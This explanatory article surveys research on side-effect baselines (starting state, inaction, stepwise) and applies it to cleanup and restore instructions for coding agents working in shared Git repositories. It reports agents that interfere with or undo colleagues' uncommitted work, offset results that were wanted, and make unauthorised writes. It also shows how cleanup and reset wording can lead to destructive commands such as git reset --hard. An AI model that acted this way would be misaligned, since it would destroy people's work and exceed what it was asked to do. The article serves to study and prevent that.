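# "Leave things as you found them": what cleanup and restore instructions ask of AI agents when people are working too

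## What does it mean to measure an agent's effects against a baseline?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs a command, edits a file or queries a database, then uses the result to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts this with traditional automation, which follows a script that fixes every step in advance. Since nobody maps the steps for an agent, the people who deploy it have to tell it in general terms how to behave. They do much of this in a system prompt, which Real Python's *system prompt* defines as a block of instructions that outranks all user inputs and sets the assistant's role, goals and constraints. Some agents also read standing instruction files, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's coding agent reads. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, this file persists across all sessions in a project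 and the whole team shares it.

A user may ask an agent to clean up when it finishes, to restore the original state, or to leave the workspace as it found it. The workspace can be a project folder, a database or a cloud account, and the agent may well share it. While the agent works, a colleague might save a document, a scheduled program might write a log, or a second agent might edit the same code. Checking whether the agent left things as it found them therefore requires a reference state to compare the result with. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems call this reference state a baseline, and they have found that the choice of baseline affects whose changes count as damage.

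### A few terms from Git

Programmers usually keep a shared project under Git, a version-control system, which is a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. A commit is one saved version. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* describes it as a snapshot that a person can later return to or compare with. The worktree is the directory of files as they stand on disk at the moment. (Git's glossary says "working tree" for the files alone and "worktree" for the files plus some bookkeeping, a difference that rarely matters.)

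An edit to a file is an uncommitted change until someone commits it. A worktree with uncommitted changes is dirty, and one that matches the last commit is clean. A file that Git has never stored is untracked. The command `git status` lists the modified and untracked files, and `git diff` prints a diff, which shows the exact lines added and removed. By default, the diff leaves out changes in the staging area, where people collect changes for the next commit.

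Commits matter for cleanup because they make mistakes recoverable. According to Git's guide, Git cannot recover data that has not been committed. An afternoon of a colleague's uncommitted work may therefore exist in only one copy.

A diff works like an effect measurement because it compares the current files with a reference state and lists the differences. Research on side effects makes the same kind of comparison but expresses the result as a number.

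### The side-effect penalty

The problem comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer will think of every kind of damage. One alternative is to penalise change in general. There is some reason to expect this to work, since the present state of a room partly reflects what people want and a random disruption is more likely to spoil it than to improve it.

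Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as a formula. At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The state of the world at step t is sₜ, and aₜ is the action the agent takes in it. The task reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is what the designer gives the agent for doing the task. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation. With a sensible β, an agent will walk around a vase rather than break it to save a little time, but will still break eggs to make an omelette. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the field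 and finds that most proposals fit this general form.

Baseline and deviation measure are separate choices, and the 2018 paper tests them in combination. One of its measures, unreachability, asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so one broken vase costs as much as a hundred. The authors' own proposal, relative reachability, repairs this by looking at every state x the world could be in:

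d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if no route exists. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. An undiscounted version counts only whether the agent can reach x at all. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces a third measure, attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could do at a range of other goals.

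The test worlds are tiny grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. For each penalty, the researchers trained the agent over 10,000 episodes, tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, kept the value that gave the best behaviour, and averaged over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. A perfect simulator calculated what would have happened without the agent. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and concede that tracking reachability between all pairs of states, as their method does, is infeasible in much larger worlds.

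### The starting state and the sushi belt

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every step. It is the obvious choice, and it works well as long as the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Some safe exploration methods use it to teach an agent to return to where it started.

The starting-state baseline fails in a grid that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. It can take a path that leaves the dish alone or an equally long one that pushes the dish off the belt. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, the agent pushed the sushi off the belt and scored 0, which was worse than the 0.8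 it scored without any penalty.

Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains an intact dish. Measured against the starting state, when the dish was whole, this counts as a loss, and the formula penalises the agent for it no matter who ate the dish. Saving the dish avoids the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference: preventing or undoing changes that other people or processes make. A smaller weight on the penalty would not have helped, because the two paths are otherwise equal and any positive penalty makes the agent prefer saving the dish. Two years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had predicted that an agent penalised for its distance from the initial state would resist natural change and the actions of other agents. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports the same failure in a different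 grid, where an agent using the starting-state version of attainable utility stops a moving pallet from reaching a person.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines an incentive to interfere precisely. It starts from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and removes the task reward so that only the side-effect term remains. If some other course of action then scores higher than the default, the term creates an incentive to interfere. With such a term, the agent in the sushi restaurant would take the dish even if it had no task.

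Using the starting state as the baseline leads to interference under some deviation measures but not all. An agent penalised for plain unreachability left the sushi alone, because the starting state was unreachable whatever it did. The penalty was at its maximum throughout, so it gave the agent no reason to prefer one path over the other.

The choice of deviation measure, d, also matters when changes are reversible, as most changes to files are. The agent in the grid could only prevent the sushi from being eaten, because eating it is irreversible, but an agent can delete a file that a colleague adds to a folder. Deleting the file lowers the penalty if d counts plain differences from the starting state, but not if d is undiscounted relative reachability, because then a change that the agent could reverse adds no penalty in the first place. The prediction that a starting-state baseline rewards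 undoing other people's work therefore holds only if d penalizes reversible differences.

### Inaction and the rescued vase

The inaction baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be now had the agent never acted. The 2018 paper's notation for this is sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at time t after doing nothing since time 0. In the restaurant, this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in the imagined world too and the agent gets no penalty for it. Every deviation measure reached near-optimal scores there with this baseline.

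In another experiment, a vase on a conveyor belt will smash at the far end unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. The agent should lift the vase off and then stand still for the rest of the 20 steps. Under the inaction baseline, with either unreachability or relative reachability in its discounted form, the agent lifted the vase, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every step until the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions, including effects that someone wanted. The starting-state baseline does well in this case because the vase was intact at the start.

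Some offsetting is desirable, and Lindner and colleagues distinguish it from the harmful kind. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and it ought to close the door behind it, because the open door was only a means to the errand. The unbroken vase, however, was the point of the task, so reversing it defeats the purpose. In a software project, deleting a scratch file (a temporary file that the agent made for its own use) is like closing the door, whereas reverting a requested bug fix is like putting the vase back. Both actions bring the project closer to the state it would be in without the agent, so the inaction baseline doesn't distinguish between them.

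How long ago a change was made also matters. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) regard a little short-term offsetting as harmless or even useful, but warn against reversing changes made long ago, because other people may since have made decisions that depend on those changes.

### One step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the reference state, written sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it. In the 2018 experiments, agents using this baseline behaved well in both belt worlds with every deviation measure.

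The comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and one step later the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at that point would also have led to a broken vase, so the comparison shows no difference. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates a stretch of future from both the actual state and the baseline state, taking no further action in either, and compares the two futures. The broken vase then counts against the agent's action of putting it on the belt.

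Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to undo an action before it causes harm, as Krakovna and colleagues show in their 2020 paper with the shopping trip. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In a company's systems, an agent that pauses a nightly backup to free the database for its own work would likewise have nothing to gain by turning the backup on again. The 2020 paper therefore recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the beginning of the episode. Four of its five authors had also written the 2018 paper, whose best results relied on the stepwise version.

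Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is generally true for a cleaning robot. But if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing at any given moment, the car crashes, as the 2018 paper points out, and almost any side effect looks acceptable compared with a crash.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) conclude in *SafeLife 1.0*, which presents a larger grid world for testing such agents, that "every baseline has its disadvantage." They add that a starting-state baseline requires no computation, only a stored copy, whereas an inaction baseline requires a simulation of what would have happened otherwise. This difference is greater in a shared folder, where an agent can list the files before it begins but cannot simulate what its colleagues would have done. Lindner and colleagues call for a new baseline that permits desirable offsetting and blocks the undesirable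 kind, and describe the problem as unsolved.

### What each baseline takes for granted

Turner offers a more general explanation of why the three baselines fail in different cases. Each rests on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that somebody had already arranged the world well when the agent arrived. For the inaction baseline, it is that the processes under way at that point would have led to a good state. For the stepwise baseline, it is that those processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline with other agents in mind, including humans.

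This is more useful for judging a real workspace than any of the scores. The first assumption fits a test machine that an engineer has set up carefully and nobody else touches. It does not fit a repository that three people are editing, because the state of the repository at nine in the morning is only a stage in work they meant to continue. Measuring against that state would count the changes they make during the rest of the day as disturbances.

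The core papers in this literature date from 2018 to 2022 and concern agents that learn from an explicit numerical reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places the reachability work in reinforcement learning and observes that, for language-model agents, researchers have mostly looked for risky actions at evaluation time. One such test, ToolEmu, has a language model imitate the real tools so that dangerous actions have no consequences. Someone who writes "restore the original state" in a system prompt doesn't specify a penalty weight or a way to measure deviation. Baseline, interference and offsetting are still useful terms for describing what a language-model agent might do, but the grid experiments are not evidence of how often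 it does it.

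## Which state do cleanup and restore instructions refer to?

Cleanup and restore instructions that sound alike can refer to different states. Suppose a developer has uncommitted edits in `report.py` and an untracked file, `notes.txt`, in the same folder. The developer then asks an agent to fix a bug in `billing.py` and adds a cleanup instruction.

"Leave the folder as you found it" refers to the state on arrival, including the half-finished edit and the notes. "Leave the worktree clean" refers to the last saved version, called the latest commit. "Clean the folder" refers to a general standard of tidiness rather than a past state, and by that standard the notes may look like clutter. "Reset the branch" means returning the branch, a line of successive commits, to an earlier version, but it doesn't specify which one. If the agent picks last Friday's version, the branch also loses whatever colleagues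 have committed since then.

Of the four, only the state on arrival is a starting-state baseline. Published prompts and guides contain all four, sometimes two in one sentence. They tend not to specify whose changes the instruction covers, which moment to use as the reference, or whether the work the user asked for is exempt.

### A clean worktree

In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, a cloud-based coding agent that ran on a model called codex-1. *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the model's system message in an appendix, to help developers understand and adapt its default behaviour. For tasks that involve changing files, the message contains a short list of Git instructions. Codex-1 must not create new branches. It must commit its changes, and if the automatic pre-commit checks fail, it must fix the problems and try again. It should then run `git status` to confirm the commit, and this step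 includes the instruction: "You must leave your worktree in a clean state." The last instructions are that only committed code will count and that codex-1 must not alter existing commits.

A worktree is clean when its files match what Git's glossary calls the current head, normally the latest commit on the branch. The head moves forward with each commit, so an agent can make its worktree clean by committing its changes, without undoing anything. OpenAI evidently wanted the agent to save its work this way, since a bug fix left uncommitted would not have counted. Under a starting-state baseline, with a deviation measure that counts any difference, the same fix would be a deviation.

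The instruction is less clear about whose changes it covers. The agent has to commit "your changes", but it has to clean "your worktree", which means every file in the directory. Suppose codex-1 were working in the developer's folder, and it fixed `billing.py` and committed that one file. `git status` would still list `report.py` as modified and `notes.txt` as untracked, so the agent would not have met the condition even though it had committed all of its own changes.

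The agent could commit the developer's edit as well, which would put half-finished work into the project's history, perhaps under a message about a billing bug. It could discard the edit, which Git cannot recover. It could also move the edit to Git's stash, which holds changes set aside for later, and the developer would come back to a file without the morning's work in it. All three options make `report.py` match the latest commit, but they change the folder from how the agent found it. If the agent leaves the edit and the notes alone, the folder is as it was but not clean. An agent therefore cannot satisfy both "clean" and "as found" when the user already has uncommitted work at the start.

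The codex-1 message has no rule for this case. Its ban on altering existing commits protects work that people have committed, but the message doesn't mention uncommitted work.

The omission mattered little in the setting for which OpenAI wrote the instruction. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), each agent ran in its own cloud container and had no access to the files on the user's computer, so "your worktree" was an accurate description. A setup phase cloned the repository and installed the software it needed before codex-1 took control. A fresh clone matches the last commit, so the state on arrival and the last saved version were the same, apart from anything the setup had written. There was also little opportunity for concurrent changes, because tasks typically took between 1 and 30 minutes and, at launch, users could not correct the agent's course while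 it worked. Afterwards they looked at a diff and decided whether to use it.

In the same addendum, OpenAI wrote that if Codex ran on a user's local computer, its mistakes could include accidentally destroying data in any directory it could write to. A developer who copied the sentence about the clean worktree into a local agent's instruction file would be applying the rule without the conditions that had made it safe.

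### "Before you started"

SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model edit code and run commands, has a message that does name the state on arrival. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper about which parts of its history an agent should keep in view, reprints it. When the agent submits its work, the message gives it steps to complete before submitting again. If the agent has changed the code since it last ran the script that reproduces the bug, it should run the script again. It should then delete the script and, if it has modified any test files, "revert them to the state they had before you started fixing the issue."

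This message comes close to a starting-state baseline in plain English because it specifies the moment to restore to, though it covers only test files. The agent can keep the changes it was asked to make as long as the task doesn't involve tests, and an earlier part of the prompt tells it to change only non-test files. If someone reused the message when asking the agent to correct an existing test, the agent would have to undo the correction.

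It is harder to say whose changes the agent should revert. The condition applies to files that the agent has modified, but the agent must restore the whole file, including any lines that someone else has added in the meantime. The instruction to delete the reproduction script avoids this ambiguity because it is an own-changes instruction and names something the agent made.

The message then suggests the command `git checkout --` followed by the file's path. According to Git's page on the command, it takes the file's contents from the index, also called the staging area, or from a version that the user specifies. *OS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents adapt Linux code to Windows or vice versa, uses the same message with a newer command, `git restore`. Git's documentation says that this command also takes the contents from the index by default. Neither command depends on when the agent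 started.

The table shows the results for one test file. A is the version in the last commit, B contains an edit by the user, and C adds a further edit to B. In each case the agent then modifies the file without staging its change. The last column gives the result of `git reset --hard`, which makes the tracked files match a commit, here the latest one.

| What the user did before the agent started | State on arrival | After `git restore` | After `git reset --hard` |
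|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing since the last commit | A | A | A |
| Edited the file without staging the edit | B | A | A |
| Edited the file and staged the edit | B | B | A |
| Staged an edit, then edited the file again | C | B | A |

In the first and third rows, the suggested command does what the wording describes. In the second and fourth, following the wording keeps the user's work, but running the command destroys some or all of it. The index can also change while the agent is working. If the agent has staged its own edit to the test file, `git restore` restores the staged version, so the edit remains.

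The mismatch is more awkward because the user also tells the agent in the prompt, "I've already taken care of all changes to any of the test files" that the request describes. Taken at face value, this means the user has recently worked on the tests. If the user has left those changes in the folder without staging or committing them, they are in the second row of the table. An agent that edited one of the files and then ran the suggested command would delete the changes the user had mentioned.

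Benchmarks rarely reveal the difference because normally nobody edits a test file between the last commit and when the agent starts, so only the case in the first row occurs.

*OS-Bench* also has prompts for three other agent programs, which keep the command but drop the description of the state. An agent that has modified test files must `git restore` them. Two of the three prompts also tell it to delete the tests it wrote. All three forbid every other Git command, and an agent that breaks the rule fails at once. A benchmark may have good reasons for such a ban, but the ban would work badly in a shared project. The agent could overwrite a file with `git restore` but could not first run `git status` or `git diff` to check whether the file held uncommitted work. SWE-agent's message does include a diff, but introduces it as a list of "all of your changes", even though a diff doesn't show who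 changed each line.

### Tidiness without a reference state

Some cleanup instructions don't refer to an earlier state. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) provides a file of instructions for writing and carrying out long plans, and reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The file's section on repeating steps and recovering from failures ends with "Keep the environment clean after completion."

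The environment could be just the project folder, or it could also include a test database or the servers the agent has started. "After completion" specifies when the condition must hold, but not which state to compare the environment with. After seven hours in a shared project, the environment may contain many new things that the agent did not make.

The surrounding text suggests a narrower meaning. Elsewhere in the file, OpenAI asks for steps that people can run several times "without causing damage or drift", so a clean environment may mainly mean one where leftovers from the plan's own steps don't disturb the next run. The agent has to work this out for itself, because OpenAI tells it to resolve ambiguities autonomously and not to ask the user for next steps. The file does require a plan to spell out backups or safe fallbacks for any destructive operation, a precaution that the codex-1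 message lacks. It also requires every plan to define its terms of art in plain language, but it doesn't define "clean" itself.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, which deals with projects too long for one session, defines a "clean state" as code that would be fit to merge into the main branch, the version of a project that its developers share. The codex-1 message uses the same two words but sets a different test. A program full of bugs meets Git's definition as soon as someone commits it, but it fails Anthropic's. An agent working to Anthropic's definition has to judge the quality of the code, which it can't do by comparing the code with a stored copy.

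When the goal is tidiness, cleaning up can take a folder further from the state the agent found it in. GitHub's *Cleanup specialist* describes an agent whose whole job is cleaning and gives a sample request to clean up "any messy or inconsistent code" in one directory. The agent's tasks include merging duplicate code and deleting outdated documentation and redundant comments. It is supposed to change this existing material whoever wrote it. Because the cleanup is the requested result, penalizing every difference from the starting state would mean penalizing every successful edit. GitHub instead limits the risk by telling the agent to work on one improvement at a time and to test before and after.

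The same standard is more likely to cause trouble when it is an afterthought to some other task. SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene*, part of a guide to working with agents, recommends leaving repositories "clean, reviewable, and maintainable". It lists typical residue, including temporary files, commented-out code and outdated text, and recommends cleaning after each step, after each task and periodically across the whole codebase. Straight after a step, most of the residue in the files involved probably comes from the agent, but in a sweep of the whole codebase, the same list covers everyone's work. A block of commented-out code looks equally untidy whether it is left over from debugging or a colleague has disabled it for the afternoon.

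### Resetting to an earlier version

An earlier version can be the most exact target if the instruction gives its commit identifier, which always refers to the same version. A branch name is less stable. If a colleague adds a commit to the main branch while the agent is working, "reset to main" will refer to a different version than it did when the agent started. "Reset the branch" doesn't specify a version, so the agent has to choose one.

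A restore instruction also leaves the agent to choose how much to undo. Atlassian's *Learn undoing changes with Bitbucket*, a tutorial for users of its code-hosting service, describes three modes of `git reset`. The `--soft` mode moves only the head to the selected commit. The `--mixed` mode also undoes the changes in the index, and `--hard` undoes those in the working directory as well. The developer's edit to `report.py` stays on disk after a soft or mixed reset but is lost after a hard one.

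A commit identifier specifies which version to restore and from what moment, but not whose changes the agent may remove. Resetting the branch to that commit removes every later commit, regardless of author, including the agent's own fix to `billing.py` if it has already committed it. Using a version from before the agent's arrival also puts more of people's work at risk than using the starting-state baseline. If the reference is last Friday's version, the agent has a reason to undo even what people did on Monday morning, before anyone had called on it.

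In February 2026 OpenAI itself warned about short phrases of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the risks of a later coding model, simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask dangerous operations that lead to data loss, a corrupted repository or breaches of security boundaries. It gives four examples:

- `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.
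- `git clean -xfd` deletes untracked files and directories, including those that Git has been set to ignore, where developers often keep passwords and local settings.
- `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits to tracked files.
- `push --force` overwrites a branch on the shared server and can remove commits that colleagues have already uploaded.

An agent that translates "clean" and "reset" word for word into Git would choose two of these commands, `git clean` and `git reset`, although neither instruction specifies what the agent may delete. `git clean` also doesn't reliably produce what Git's glossary calls a clean working tree. In the developer's folder, it would delete `notes.txt` but leave the edit to `report.py` in place. The agent would need a second destructive command to discard that edit before `git status` showed no changes.

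OpenAI warns of a risk but gives no figures for how often either phrase leads to one of these commands. It observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert them. When the agent runs on a user's own computer, a default sandbox also restricts its file edits to the current workspace. This should keep a mistaken `rm -rf` from deleting files elsewhere on the disk, but it wouldn't protect `report.py` and `notes.txt`, which are both inside the workspace.

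## When does restoring the starting state undo someone else's work?

A command such as `git reset --hard` destroys a colleague's work because it discards changes regardless of who made them. An agent can cause the same loss by carefully restoring files to a starting-state baseline. Counting the files in one small repository shows when this happens and when it doesn't.

### Forty files

In a hypothetical case, a folder under Git has 40 files, one of which already has an uncommitted edit by the user. The agent edits three other files, as the user asked, and creates four scratch files. Meanwhile a colleague, or the user in another window, edits two more files in the same folder and adds a new one. Nobody commits any of these changes.

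As a deviation measure, count the files that differ from the reference state, leaving out the three that the agent was supposed to edit:

d(s; s′) = |{ f ∉ T : s(f) ≠ s′(f) }|

Here f is a file path, T is the set of the three requested files, s(f) is the file's content in the actual folder, and s′(f) is its content in the reference state. Both s(f) and s′(f) can take the value "missing", so an added or deleted file counts as a difference. Unlike undiscounted relative reachability, this measure counts changes that someone could easily reverse.

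The table follows the count as the agent removes more and more.

| Reference state | When the task is done | After deleting the scratch files | After also undoing the colleague's work | After also discarding the user's earlier edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Last commit | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| World without the agent (inaction) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The 7 differences from the starting state are the agent's four scratch files and the colleague's three changes. Deleting the scratch files lowers the count to 3 and removes everything the agent left behind. The agent can lower the count further only by restoring the two files that the colleague edited and deleting the one that the colleague added. An agent that wipes out the colleague's afternoon of work therefore gets a better score (a perfect 0) than one that stops where it should (3).

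The last commit is a worse reference because the user's earlier edit also counts as a difference, so the agent reaches 0 differences only when both the user and the colleague have lost their work. The inaction baseline reverses the incentive, since the count is 0 once the scratch files are gone and rises to 3 if the agent undoes the colleague's work.

These numbers depend on how people behave. If the colleague commits the three changes, the count against the latest commit falls from 8 to 5, because the changes are now part of that commit. The count against the starting state stays at 7. The inaction counts hold only if the colleague would have done the same work without the agent. If the agent renamed a function and the colleague edited one file only to use the new name, that edit would not exist without the agent. The inaction count then begins at 5, falls to 1 after the cleanup, and reaches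 0 only if the agent reverts the colleague's edit. The inaction baseline therefore protects independent work better than work done in reaction to the agent.

The stepwise inaction baseline protects both kinds, but it gives the agent no reason to clean up. Deleting a scratch file leaves the folder different from how it would be had the agent done nothing at that step. The agent therefore receives one penalty for creating the file and another for deleting it.

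The starting-state count also creates an incentive to interfere, as Krakovna and colleagues define it in their 2020 paper. An agent that has no task and stays idle all day ends with a count of 3 because of the colleague's changes, but it can end at 0 by undoing them. It could also keep the count at 0 all day by making the folder read-only in the morning.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a controlled version of this case with agents that modify their own harness, the software around a model that holds its settings, tools and files. In each of 300 tasks, one change altered the harness and a later, legitimate change altered it again. The recovery method had to undo the earlier change and keep the later one. Restoring a complete snapshot from before the earlier change failed all 300 times. The definition of success guaranteed this result, because the snapshot predates the later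 change. The result therefore confirms that restoring an old snapshot erases later work, but it doesn't measure how agents tend to behave.

The researchers also tried restoring only the parts that the earlier change had touched. This worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was elsewhere in the harness, but in only 159 when both changes were in the same part, such as when each added an item to the same list. In the repository, the narrow method means deleting the four scratch files and leaving every other path alone. It would have the same problem if the colleague had typed into a file that the agent was also editing, because restoring the whole file would remove the colleague's lines.

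### What has to be true for this to happen

The count rewards interference only if somebody or something else changes the folder while the agent is working. If the colleague had taken the day off, the starting state and the world without the agent would have been identical, and both counts would have gone from 4 to 0. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a starting-state baseline counts all natural dynamics as side effects, which in a company's systems would include every log entry and every nightly backup.

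The reference also has to remain the snapshot taken at the start. If the agent takes a new snapshot each time the colleague saves a file, the colleague's work becomes part of the reference, so the agent has no reason to remove it. But the new snapshot also includes any scratch files that exist at that moment, so the agent has no reason to delete those either.

The agent must then be able to undo the changes. In the example it can, because Git holds the committed versions of the two edited files and deleting a new file requires no stored information. If the colleague had continued the user's uncommitted edit, the agent would have needed a copy from that morning to return the file to its state on arrival. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents that write to the same resources. According to the paper, it is often impossible to work out how to reverse a write afterward, because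 the write destroys the information needed to reverse it, as when a command deletes a database. Each tool in the system therefore saves what a reversal would need before it acts, and the system treats outgoing e-mail and payments as unrecoverable.

An agent that cannot undo a change may still be able to prevent it, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did. Because the colleague's edits are uncommitted, removing them can be harder to reverse than the edits themselves.

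Finally, restoring the starting state undoes other people's work only if no separate rule protects that work. Suppose the system prompt forbids the agent to alter any file that it didn't create and wasn't told to edit. That rule excludes the steps that take the count from 3 to 0, so the lowest score within the rules is 3. File permissions could have the same effect. The agent can't literally restore the original state, but it can tell the user which three files still differ. The penalty formula from reinforcement learning has no term for a rule like this, but a written instruction can easily include such a rule.

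### Where the starting state is a good reference

Much agent work happens where nobody else can reach it. OpenAI's codex-1 prompt assumed a private container, and benchmarks for agents usually do too. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each run has a fresh environment with its own database tables. The benchmark saves the tables before and after the run and identifies which rows were added, deleted or changed. Any difference that the task doesn't call for counts as a side effect and makes the agent fail the whole task, unless it is in a field the task exempts, such as a timestamp.

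This strict starting-state baseline is fair because isolation ensures, as Pysklo and colleagues put it, that the difference "reflects only the actions of the evaluated agent." In the shared repository, the same check would fail an agent that had done the task and deleted all four scratch files, because the task doesn't account for three of the remaining differences.

Repeated trials need a reset between runs so that leftovers from one attempt don't affect the next. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns one policy for the task and another that returns the environment to a state from which it can try again. It also learns to estimate when it is about to do something the reset policy could not reverse, and aborts before doing it. This greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the environment by hand.

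*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database to replay the reference solution and never puts it back. A program that reads the database afterwards scores the reference solution instead of the agent's work, as the researchers' own test software did. The database contained the agent's finished work when the scoring function started, so leaving it as found would have prevented the error.

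An agent that has renamed half the files in a folder before noticing its mistake can correct its plan, but the files keep their new names. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that methods that correct only the information an agent works from don't restore what its earlier actions changed in the environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can use what it learned when it continues. In a shared folder, rolling everything back to the checkpoint would also erase whatever a colleague had saved since.

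### A check that anyone can repeat

Another advantage of the starting state is that people can settle disputes by checking a stored copy. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, score agents on mock versions of five office services by comparing the databases before and after a run. The score depends only on the result, and grading the same result twice gives the same score. *ComplexMCP* (2026) uses a measure similar to the file count above. It represents the state of each program as a nested list of settings and counts the elements that changed but should not have.

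State comparison has no monopoly on exactness, though. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 e-mail, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task the researchers specified which writes the user had authorised. A program then extracted every successful write from the record of the run and subtracted the authorised ones. Something was left over in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. (The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, and 8.4% on the rest.)

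Applied to the repository, this method would not count the colleague's three changes, because the agent didn't make them. If the agent undid them, that would count as three unauthorised writes. But cleaning up would earn the agent no credit, since creating a scratch file and then deleting it adds two writes to the record even though the folder ends up unchanged. The method also requires a record of every write.

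Shell commands often don't provide such a record. Running a test suite may leave a cache folder behind, and installing a package may rewrite a file that lists the versions in use. Neither change appears in the text of the command. An agent that lists its own changes from memory could easily omit them, but a comparison with the starting state would find them.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much evidence lies outside the record. One language model read the record of what an agent had done and said, while another inspected the files and accounts the agent left behind. Of the 127 real harms on which both gave a verdict, both caught 66, only the model inspecting the files and accounts caught 33, only the model reading the record caught 10, and neither caught 18. In one episode, the agent had replaced the user's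 payment card with a decoy, and the record showed only that it had written a card.

Most of these tasks involved attacks or deliberate misuse, so the figures don't show how often an agent leaves a stray cache folder. The inspecting model also raised more false alarms than the model that read the record, 14 against 6 on 86 harmless episodes. In one case it missed, an agent had deleted documents and the model could not tell the missing files from files that had never existed, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the starting state.

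None of these checks requires anyone to bring the count to zero. In the repository, a comparison with the starting state gives the user a list of seven paths. Listing the colleague's files is harmless, but it becomes a problem when the agent treats all seven paths as things to remove.

### The starting state as evidence of what people want

The starting state is easy to store and compare, but Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give a reason to respect it for its own sake. They argue that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been acting, the state of that place is "already optimized for what humans want." In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot can infer that the vase matters because Alice has been walking around the room for some time without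 breaking it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. It describes what Alice might want by a set of weights θ on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases. It then asks which weights would best explain the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every history τ that ends in s₀

The algorithm looks for the θ that maximizes this probability, adds the inferred preferences to the reward for the robot's own task, and plans using the combined reward. The original version needs hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and recovered a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

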